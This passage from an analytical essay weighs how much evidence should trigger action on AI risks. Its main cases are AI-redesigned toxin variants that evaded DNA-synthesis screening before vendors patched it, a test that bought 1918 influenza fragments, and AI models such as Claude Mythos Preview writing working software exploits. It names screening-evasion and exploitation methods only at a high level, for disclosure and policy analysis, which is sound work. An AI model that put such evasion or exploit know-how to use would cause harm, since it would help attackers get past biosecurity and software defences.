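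A White House biosecurity official called the result the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and modeled the response on a computer emergency response team. The group told only people who could help, and kept the flaw confidential until there was a patch.

James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that his first response was "gratitude and excitement", whereas software makers in the 1990s often denied reports of weaknesses in their products. According to Wittmann, all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

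The team did not yet know whether the ricin patch would work for anything else. They spent the following months on a much larger test, with 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They generated roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through the screening programs before and after an upgrade. They also used software to predict each variant's shape, and counted a variant as more likely to work if the prediction was confident and the shape was close to the original.

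The old programs flagged nearly all the natural proteins but did much worse on the variants. One caught only about 23 percent of them, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most of the vendors had upgraded, the average detection rate was 72 percent. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that only about 3 percent of potentially dangerous sequences still got through. The figures differ because the 72 percent covers all the variants, many of which had probably stopped working, while the 3 percent is the share missed among those most likely to work. The vendors had concentrated on the second group because missing a broken toxin matters little.

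Three percent would be a serious gap if an attacker could keep trying unnoticed. Suppose that each design has an independent 3 percent chance of getting through. Someone who orders ten has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, chance that at least one does. But the chance that all ten get through is 0.03¹⁰, which is practically zero, and a single flag is enough for the company to examine the whole order and the person who placed it. This is like an exploit that sets off an alarm when it fails. (Real designs aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

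In July 2024 the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organizations, about the flaw and explained where to get the updated software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

Nobody involved needed to see an attack before acting. Twist fixed its screening even though it had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and Twist's Diggans told reporters that the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero".

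### Who may see the data?

The first patch took a week or two, but Wittmann said the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Software companies usually face this question only until a patch is widely installed. But this patch couldn't help with suppliers that don't screen orders at all, and Ticong notes that some still don't.

Some of the experts the team consulted wanted everything published so that people could check the work and build better defenses, while others wanted as little as possible published. The first version submitted to *Science* left out so much that the journal rejected it as too vague to reproduce. Niels Ferguson had a similar problem when he withheld the details of his attack on Intel's video encryption.

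The team published the paper but placed the most sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers of material on the podcast. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds whether the screening programs caught each one, and the third holds the code. The team sorted the material by marginal risk, meaning how much each item would help someone who could already set up the public design tools.

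Researchers who want access have to give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Rejected applicants get the reasons and can dispute them. The committee can release material once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, no leading scientific journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before, as far as the company knows. In 2012, the bird flu details were hard to withhold partly because there was no workable way to share them only with people who needed them.

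The arrangement let the team include more data in the published paper than in the draft they released in December 2024. Alexanian said that even the draft had impressed biologists who were used to papers on AI risk with hardly any data, often because the researchers had been afraid to share it. The evidence that skeptics complain about is therefore sometimes thin because researchers withheld data out of caution, and a reader outside the field can't easily tell whether data was withheld or never existed.

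### Designs on a computer

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, approved of the project but pointed out that the team had not made any of the proteins. Nobody knew how many of the 76,000 variants would be poisonous. The variants were a PoC against screening software, but far from a working exploit. Casadevall wanted laboratory tests to check whether they were poisonous, but thought this would be difficult because international treaties against biological weapons might forbid the tests.

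The team could answer that the screening programs were supposed to recognize dangerous proteins even when their sequences had been altered. A program that can't distinguish dangerous variants from harmless ones has a gap, even if a particular variant doesn't work. The fix was also quick, so there was little to gain by waiting for proof that the variants worked. But this answer doesn't help estimate how much danger the gap had created.

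Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues had already run part of this test legally, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by redesigning harmless proteins with the same kind of AI tools and checking in the laboratory whether the new versions still worked. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that the AI tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein from the patched screening software without stopping the protein from working.

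Like the laboratory trial of AI and novices, this result is reassuring, but only about the patched software. If the vendors had waited for the laboratory results before fixing anything, the old programs, which missed many of the less altered variants, would have stayed in use for well over a year.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues also tested whether the patched programs could recognize redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two of the four programs did this well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers concluded that patched programs are effective against the design tools in wide use, but warned that the programs would stop working if future tools could design functional proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, and no system that does this is ready for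 use. Diggans would like someone to repeat the original study every six months.

### The 1918 influenza test

The hypothesis about patches fits the cases so far, but it fits less well with a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024. Rey Edison and Shay Toner, supervised by Kevin Esvelt, tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from many DNA suppliers. They used simple ways of evading the suppliers' screening, and most of the suppliers shipped the DNA. Together, the packages contained all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus, according to an account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The researchers did not make the virus.

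Each supplier was a named defender with control over its own screening, so the hypothesis predicts a fast fix, but there doesn't seem to have been one across the industry. In 2025, staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, ordered a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to their shared office and received it "with zero questions", as they recount in *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. One order doesn't show how common this is, and a short fragment is harmless by itself, but the MIT researchers had warned about this kind of order.

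One reason may be that shipping a fragment isn't always a mistake. Scientists study the 1918 virus for good reasons, and a supplier may decide to trust the customer. Microsoft similarly replied in 1997 that the password tool pwdump did not reveal a flaw. This argument is much weaker for the ricin variants, because the software did not flag them and so nobody had decided to trust the customer.

Cost is probably another reason. A few vendors could fix the software for a large part of the industry, and honest customers would hardly notice. Checking customers more carefully takes staff and delays orders, and a supplier that does it alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Similarly, after Heartbleed, far more owners installed the patch than replaced their certificates.

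A patchable system therefore seems to help, but the defender also has to agree that the demonstration revealed a failure, and the fix has to be cheap enough for the defender to make alone. The evidence for this is mostly one success, the Microsoft project, which also had a powerful sponsor, private contact with chief executives, and few vendors to deal with. Any of these might explain its speed.

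If the cost of acting alone is the obstacle, a rule that applies to every supplier should help. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the industry's support for binding requirements among the reasons that screening gained political momentum in the United States, along with bipartisan concern about national security and actual biosecurity incidents. The MIT test can't account for all of this momentum, since a White House order from the previous fall had already called for stress tests of screening.

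On November 5, 2026, the US government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but said some of its key terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

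The policy also leaves out everyone who doesn't receive federal money, which would include most people working alone with bad intentions. Esvelt hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers anyway. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should pass a law to close the gap, and that the text for one already exists.

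## Why do the two fields ask for different evidence?

The vendors who patched their DNA-screening software had little to lose if the danger turned out to be small. Restricting an AI model that millions of people use is a bigger step, so it seems reasonable to want stronger evidence first. How much stronger depends on the remedy's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent.

The *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which a given remedy is worth its cost. Suppose that a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a remedy costs *C* and averts a share *r* of the loss. Without the remedy, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The remedy is worth its cost if

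C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

Weather forecasters use a version of this rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it guards against. If the precaution prevents the whole loss (*r* = 1), as the example assumes, it is worth taking when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10 percent.

The figures in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. The costs and probabilities for the two AI models cover one year. Both models have low values of *r* because an attacker could switch to another model or manage without one.

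| Illustration | Cost *C* | Loss *L* | Share averted *r* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a program | $20,000 | $2 million | 0.9 | about 1.1% |
| Restricting an AI model that could help hackers | $1 billion | $100 billion | 0.2 | 5% |
| Restricting an AI model that could help cause a pandemic | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The patch example shows why a PoC is usually enough in computer security. Suppose that 5 percent of the reports a software project receives describe real flaws, which is close to curl's rate in 2025, and that attackers exploit 5 percent of real flaws. An unchecked report then has a 0.25 percent chance (0.05 × 0.05) of describing a flaw that attackers will exploit, which is below the 1.1 percent threshold. A working PoC proves that the flaw is real, which raises the chance to 5 percent, well above the threshold. An observed attack would raise it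 to 100 percent, but the project should already write the patch at 5 percent.

So a demonstration is enough when it raises the probability of harm above the threshold. Asking for more evidence in biology could make sense if the threshold is higher there, or if a demonstration raises that probability less.

### The worst case

The severity of a pandemic can't justify a higher standard of evidence, because a larger potential loss makes it worth acting at a lower probability. In the table, restricting a model because of pandemic risk costs 50,000 times as much as the patch, but it is worth doing at less than a tenth of the probability needed to justify the patch.

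Severity may still help explain why people ask for more evidence. If *L* is large enough, almost any remedy seems worthwhile, and anyone can make *L* larger by imagining a worse disaster. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, found that his field had published very unreliable estimates of losses. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he recalled a survey that put the cost of identity theft in one year at about $47 billion. He and a colleague concluded that such figures might be off by more than a factor of 100. If the $10 trillion in the table were 100 times too high, the threshold would be 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

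The pandemic figure has better support than those surveys, since Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Righetti's model of bioterrorism valued 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Righetti also assumed that an attack that started an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, which would be a loss of about $21 trillion at the same value per death.

The probability is much harder to agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. The illustrative threshold of 0.1 percent falls between these answers, so the two groups could agree on the formula and still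 disagree about whether to act.

Averaging their answers would not settle the matter, because the average depends mostly on the highest ones. If three people say 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent, the average is about 0.44 percent, and it would hardly change if the first person said zero.

The forecast also covers accidents and attacks without AI, which restricting a model wouldn't prevent. If AI accounted for a third of the risk, and the restriction averted a tenth of that third, *r* would be about 0.033. The threshold would then be 0.3 percent, the same as the median forecast. It would be higher for the less costly outbreaks that the forecasters were also asked to count. On these numbers, whether to restrict the model is a close call.

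Evidence short of an attack changed some of the forecasters' minds, but not by nearly enough to close the gap between the least and most worried. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results of the laboratory trial with novices, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the answers moved closer together, though the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions.

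People may also give a demonstration less weight once it has happened than they expected to beforehand. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts a similar question. Their median was also 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most did not expect this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Yet the 77 forecasters who answered later that year still had a median of 0.3 percent. The two groups were different, so individual forecasters may not have been inconsistent, but anyone who took the first survey literally would have expected a much higher median in the second.

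### Cost and reversibility

A costly remedy has a higher threshold than a cheap one against the same harm, so cost justifies asking for more evidence before restricting a model than before patching a program. But it doesn't justify asking for the same evidence for every measure a government or company might take against biological risk. A filter, a reporting rule and a ban have different thresholds because they differ in what they cost and how much loss they avert. If a filter for dangerous questions cost $10 million a year and averted the same tenth of a $10 trillion loss, its threshold would be 0.001 percent, a hundredth of the threshold for the $1 billion restriction.

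The formula also treats the decision as now or never, when people can often wait for better evidence. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, an economics paper, explains that unrecoverable policy costs are a reason to act later, while irreversible environmental damage is a reason to act sooner.

A small example shows how much waiting can matter. Suppose a laboratory trial would reveal in six months whether a model is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 1 percent chance over the year of leading to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, and a restriction would avert a tenth of that loss. Restricting a dangerous model for the whole year is therefore worth $10 billion on average, and restricting it only for the second half, after the trial, is worth $5 billion. The restriction costs $1 billion, which nobody can get back.

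If *q* is the chance that the model is dangerous, acting now is worth 10*q* − 1 billion dollars. Waiting for the trial, and paying for the restriction only if the model proves dangerous, is worth *q*(5 − 1), or 4*q*, billion dollars. Acting now is better only if *q* is more than one in six, which corresponds to a pandemic probability of about 0.17 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under the simple formula. So the chance to learn more is a good reason to ask for somewhat more evidence, though in this example it doesn't raise the threshold very much.

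The advantage of waiting disappears if the restriction is easy to lift. A company could restrict the model during the trial, at a cost of $500 million for the half year, and lift the restriction if the result is reassuring. That brings the threshold back to 0.1 percent.

Waiting for evidence is also useless if the remedy no longer works by the time the evidence arrives. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, a restriction after six months might prevent almost none of the loss, so it makes sense to wait for evidence before the release, not after it.

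### From a demonstration to a disaster

The strongest reason to ask for more evidence in biology is that a demonstration there covers less of what an attacker would have to do. A PoC runs on the same program that a victim uses, but someone who gets a correct answer about virology from a chatbot still has to do all the laboratory work.

In August 2026, SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, compared hacking with biology in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. The title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities surprised many officials. A model can find a software vulnerability, write the exploit and run it, all inside a computer. Biological harm requires physical work, so SecureBio expects dangerous ability in biology to appear as a spectrum, from slight help to help that would let many more people cause mass harm, rather than as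 a "single, clear line".

This description is fair, but people can still set a standard. Computer security also has a spectrum, from a crash to a working exploit, and people chose points on it at which to act. Legislators set blood alcohol limits although no driver becomes dangerous at one exact number. SecureBio itself doesn't argue for waiting, and wants independent testers to have access to models before release and standard tests with the same settings, so that scores for different models are comparable.

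It is less clear what such scores would prove. SecureBio combines several tests into one number, its Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily from one generation of models to the next, though some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. A reader asked below the post how anyone would show that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and isn't just better at tests. The forecasters who expected far more novices to succeed with AI in the 2025 trial had made roughly the inference this reader questioned.

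But the gap between advice and action may be smaller than that trial suggested. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on paper before assembling them by hand. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a workable plan, and counting only those people raises the completion rate to 41 percent (12 of 29).

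That figure is probably too optimistic about novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, many of the failures happened in a part of the task that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused them. The trial's reassuring result was therefore partly due to a temporary weakness in the models.

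Their colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. "Myth" is too strong, because more than nine in ten novices in each group failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, though a determined person could practice for longer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems in which a language model plans experiments and runs them on laboratory equipment, which could eventually remove some of the manual work.

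A single demonstration should change people's minds less in debates on AI risk than in computer security, because more steps separate it from harm. It should still count as evidence, and the difference between the fields should shrink as tests cover more of those steps.

### Tests that nobody may run

Security researchers can attack their own computers as often as they like, but nobody can start a pandemic to show that one is possible. Hong and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval even for a trial with a harmless virus, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had to authorize publication.

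This explains much of the difference in the available evidence, but it doesn't justify treating missing evidence as a sign of safety. If a full demonstration would be illegal whether or not a model is dangerous, its absence is equally likely in both cases and so isn't evidence for either. Responsible researchers will never supply a full demonstration, so a person who accepts nothing less is more likely to get one from an attacker.

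Skeptics can still reasonably have some doubt. The harmless substitute may be easier or harder to work with than the real thing, so the result is weaker evidence and justifies less certainty in either direction.

Repeating a trial is a more practical problem, which money can partly solve. The novice trial cost as much as nearly 700,000 of the exploits that AI agents produced in the 2025 experiment. But according to METR's post on the trial, most of that cost is fixed, and adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. The bigger obstacle, according to the post, is a shortage of people who can run such trials. Some companies are starting trials anyway. Reflection, which used a written exercise to help judge its model Beam, says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

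### Too few attacks to learn from

Security teams know roughly what share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit, because they see hundreds of new cases a year. Biologists have no comparable record that links demonstrations to attacks. Even the five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved worrying research but no confirmed plan to hurt anyone.

Being less confident about a probability is reasonable when there are few cases to check it against. Palmer and Richardson point out that a user of weather forecasts can look back after a season and work out whether acting on them was worthwhile. Pandemics are too rare for anyone to check forecasts of them this way.

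But waiting would not produce a useful record for a long time, even if the danger were serious. Righetti estimated that the AI help he considered would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. He assumed that one attack in five would start an epidemic, so the implied annual chance of an attack rises from 0.75 to 5 percent. Even at the higher rate, the average wait for the first attack would be about 20 years.

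Suppose someone thinks the two worlds are equally likely, and then five years pass without an attack. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, in the more dangerous world and 0.9925⁵, or about 96 percent, in the safer one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the more dangerous world falls only from 50 to about 45 percent. Righetti's inputs are very uncertain, but for any rare attack, a few years without one are weak evidence that AI hasn't made it more likely.

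This is the clearest case where explaining the difference doesn't justify it. The short record is a good reason to distrust any exact estimate of the risk, including a low one.

### Is there anything to fix?

People sometimes say that a warning about software is useful because someone can fix the flaw, while a warning about biology only spreads alarm. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), an essay by a software engineer who had moved into biosecurity, explains that in biology "there is no vendor", a specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible. The author imagines a world with driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed as a field. Publishing attacks there would be a disaster because nobody would be ready to respond.

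In the formula, the lack of a fix makes *r* small, which raises the threshold. In the example of a model that could help hackers, restricting the model might avert only 1 percent of the loss instead of 20 percent if criminals can download another that is nearly as good. The threshold would then be $1 billion divided by $1 billion, or 100 percent, so the restriction would barely be worth its cost even if the harm were certain.

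This is a sound reason not to restrict the model, but the missing evidence is about whether the restriction would work. An observed attack would show that the danger is real without showing that the restriction would have stopped it. The demand for proof of marginal risk makes most sense here, as a question about how much a restriction would change. People who make this demand often ask for more evidence of harm when they should ask for evidence about *r*.

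Biology also has more fixable weaknesses than the contrast suggests. Nobody can quickly make people immune to a new virus, but companies and governments can block some of the routes to making one. Williams and colleagues asked experts to suppose that AI let half of non-experts make influenza. The median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic was 1.25 percent without new safeguards and 0.4 percent with two sets of them. One set required leading models to keep their weights private and resist jailbreaks. The other required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical world and a whole package of rules, so they don't show that restricting one model would achieve much.

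### Publishing a danger and acting on it

The existence of a fix also affects whether researchers should publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addressed this question after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and news, so it released GPT-2 in stages. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that openness helps defenders. Two master's students published their own version of the model, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

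Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain less if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if a good solution exists and they can spread it easily. These factors favor publishing software vulnerabilities, because someone else may well find the same flaw, the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can carry the patch to millions of machines.

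Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix once they are published. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing how to make a virus may be even worse if no vaccine exists.

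Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks than like software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. This exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no one can fix by sending out a patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than it does with publishing software flaws.

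The strongest objection to Shevlane and Dafoe is that "AI" covers cases with very different defenses. A company can change the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, and every user gets the change at once. When AI exposed a weakness in DNA screening, the vendors fixed it as quickly as many software makers would have. Researchers can also disclose a weakness only to the people who need to know, an option Shevlane and Dafoe mention. They also describe software a little too favorably, since some patches are incomplete and many customers install them late or never. Their general warning still holds, because the answer depends on the particular weakness and who can fix it.

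How much evidence should trigger action is a separate question from whether to publish that evidence. The master-key method was complete proof that the locks were vulnerable, and any building manager could test it with a few blank keys. Publishing it may still have helped burglars more than managers. The redesigned toxins were weaker proof, since nobody knew how many would work, but telling the screening vendors about them clearly helped. So someone can accept everything Shevlane and Dafoe say about publication and still think a private demonstration should be enough for officials to act.

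Both questions arise when researchers withhold details for safety, since outsiders then can't check the work. Controlled access, like the arrangement for the redesigned toxins, addresses this problem better than waiting for an attack.

### Who pays?

The formula adds up everyone's costs and losses, but the person who decides may bear only some of them. Suppose a company would pay the whole $1 billion cost of restricting a model but bear only 1 percent of the $10 trillion loss from a pandemic. For the company, *L* is $100 billion and the threshold is 10 percent, a hundred times the threshold for society. The company could sincerely ask for much stronger evidence than the public should want.

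Software makers have a similar incentive, which is why researchers had to embarrass them in the 1990s. But flaws in a maker's software hurt its own customers, who can switch to a competitor. Most victims of a pandemic caused with an AI's help would never have been customers of the company that made the AI.

The incentive can also run the other way. An official or campaigner who calls for a restriction may lose nothing by it, while a vaccine researcher loses a useful tool. Computer security has a long history of mistaken advice from experts who did not bear the burden of it. For example, they told people to use a different random password for every account. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, cites a calculation that following this advice for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength, would mean memorizing 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits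 of π.

Who pays therefore helps explain what evidence people ask for. This doesn't justify their demands, but it is a reason to change the incentives. SecureBio suggests legal protection for developers who submit their models to independent tests and deal with the risks those tests find. This could make early evidence less threatening to the companies best placed to collect it.

### Claims that nothing can refute

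Skeptics' best reason to be strict about evidence is Herley's larger argument that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, because an attack might always come later. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't prove the password was secure.

Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can refute a statement such as "You must change your password regularly to be secure." Refuting it would require finding a secure system whose users don't change their passwords. New attacks can therefore add to the list of precautions, but nothing can remove one from it. Herley calls this a ratchet. It wastes the most effort when people have to keep repeating a precaution, as with password rules, and less when experts do the work once.

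A reader commenting on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a post on Schneier's blog about Herley's paper, objected that security is a matter of degree. Herley had already considered the claim that a precaution merely improves security. If a study finds no difference between people who take the precaution and people who don't, someone defending the claim can reply that the precaution matters only if another defense fails, as lifeboats matter only if the ship sinks. Or the attack may be so rare that the study missed it. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a study would need to follow millions of people for several years.

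The same problem affects warnings about AI and biology. Years without an attack and repeated failed experiments could not disprove the claim "This model could help a sufficiently determined terrorist," because one can always suppose a more determined terrorist. If such a claim were enough to justify restricting a model, it would also justify restricting every later model, and nobody could ever show that a restriction was unnecessary.

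Herley's argument doesn't count against PoCs, however, because a PoC refutes a claim of security, which is the kind of claim that evidence can refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that the field makes progress when someone claims that a system is secure, someone else finds a counterexample, and the defenders produce a better system and a more careful claim.

For the other kind of claim, Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference, so that people can abandon it if it doesn't. In the IEEE interview he put this more plainly, advising people to describe the evidence that would change their minds. Righetti advises AI companies to decide beforehand which trial results would make them strengthen their safeguards, which is half of what Herley recommends. A company could also name the results that would lead it to relax them.

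## What does an exploit written by an AI model prove?

A working exploit, whether written by a person or an AI model, refutes the claim that a program is secure. But when a model writes the exploit, people usually also want to draw conclusions about the model. If a company announces that its new model has broken into a web server, people could use that exploit to support at least five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

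| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The software is flawed | An input that makes the program misbehave when somebody else runs it |
| The model can exploit the flaw | A working exploit, and a record showing that the model wrote it and didn't copy a published one |
| The model does this cheaply, reliably and with little help | The number of attempts, failures and false alarms, the full cost, and what people told the model |
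| Other tools can't do it | Other models, ordinary testing tools and human experts trying the same task with similar resources |
| Attackers could use it against defended targets | Success against a realistic network whose defenders try to stop it, or an observed attack |

Publishing an exploit shows only whether the software is flawed. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of 15 known vulnerabilities. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. Critics replied that exploits for many of the flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web. Nobody doubted that the flaws were real, but without the prompts and a record of each attempt, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had worked out the attacks or looked them up.

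The same problem came up on a larger scale on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept their details secret. It also limited access to the model to about 50 organizations, mostly makers of important software, in a program called Project Glasswing.

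### Checking a crash

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Researchers can check for these automatically with AddressSanitizer. They rebuild the program with a forbidden gap on either side of each block of memory and a check before every read and write. If the program touches a gap, or a block it has already released, it stops and prints the line of code responsible. A language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but the description doesn't affect whether the rebuilt program stops. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

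A real bug may still be useless to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where the number 65,535 marks an empty place. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty place as part of that slice, writes a few bytes where it shouldn't, and crashes. The flaw was 16 years old, and extensive automated testing had missed it. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

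Crash detectors also miss logic flaws, where a program runs smoothly but does something its owner forbids. The online shop from earlier doesn't crash when it shows a customer a stranger's order, and only someone who knows what the shop should do can tell this is wrong. Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including some that let strangers make themselves administrators, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check these nearly as well as memory errors.

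### 181 exploits for Firefox

In Anthropic's best-known result, two models tried to write exploits for the same set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview got only as far as controlling registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on.

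Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 50 crashes, so the 181 exploits don't correspond to 181 flaws. The model succeeded in about 72 percent of the 250 attempts. The earlier attempts with Opus 4.6 were less systematic, but that can't explain a difference this large. Opus 4.6 could write real exploits, but it rarely succeeded. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of them worked.

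*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the models had attacked the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had disclosed this in a footnote. The missing sandbox is a good reason not to conclude from the test that Mythos Preview could take over the computer of anyone who visits a web page. It doesn't much weaken the comparison with Opus 4.6, which didn't have to get past a sandbox either. The post also objected that Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, but the test only measured the ability to exploit them.

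Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also wrote exploits that escape a browser's sandbox, in one case by combining four vulnerabilities. Since nobody had patched these vulnerabilities, readers had to rely on Anthropic's account.

In another test, the models had no list of flaws to start from. Anthropic ran each one once on about 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the first level 150 to 175 times and the second about 100 times, but got higher only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two. It reached the top level in ten programs, which is only one success per 700 entry points. All ten programs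 were fully patched, so an old exploit would not have worked on them.

Writing an exploit can also show that a flaw is worse than it looks. In the operating system FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the code that shares files over a network. The code copies part of an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but allows up to 400. Many programs defend against such flaws by placing a secret value next to the space and shutting down if the value changes. FreeBSD's settings added this defense only to functions that store text, and here the programmers had declared the space as a list of integers, so the defense was missing. Someone reading the code might have assumed that it was there and would stop an attack. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that took full control of the server, splitting the attack into six messages because it didn't fit into one. Carlini and colleagues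 say that nobody helped the model after the first request.

### Memory, money and help

A model may have read about an old flaw during training. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model picked 40 promising ones from a list of 100 and wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. It referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, and some of its success could have come from memory.

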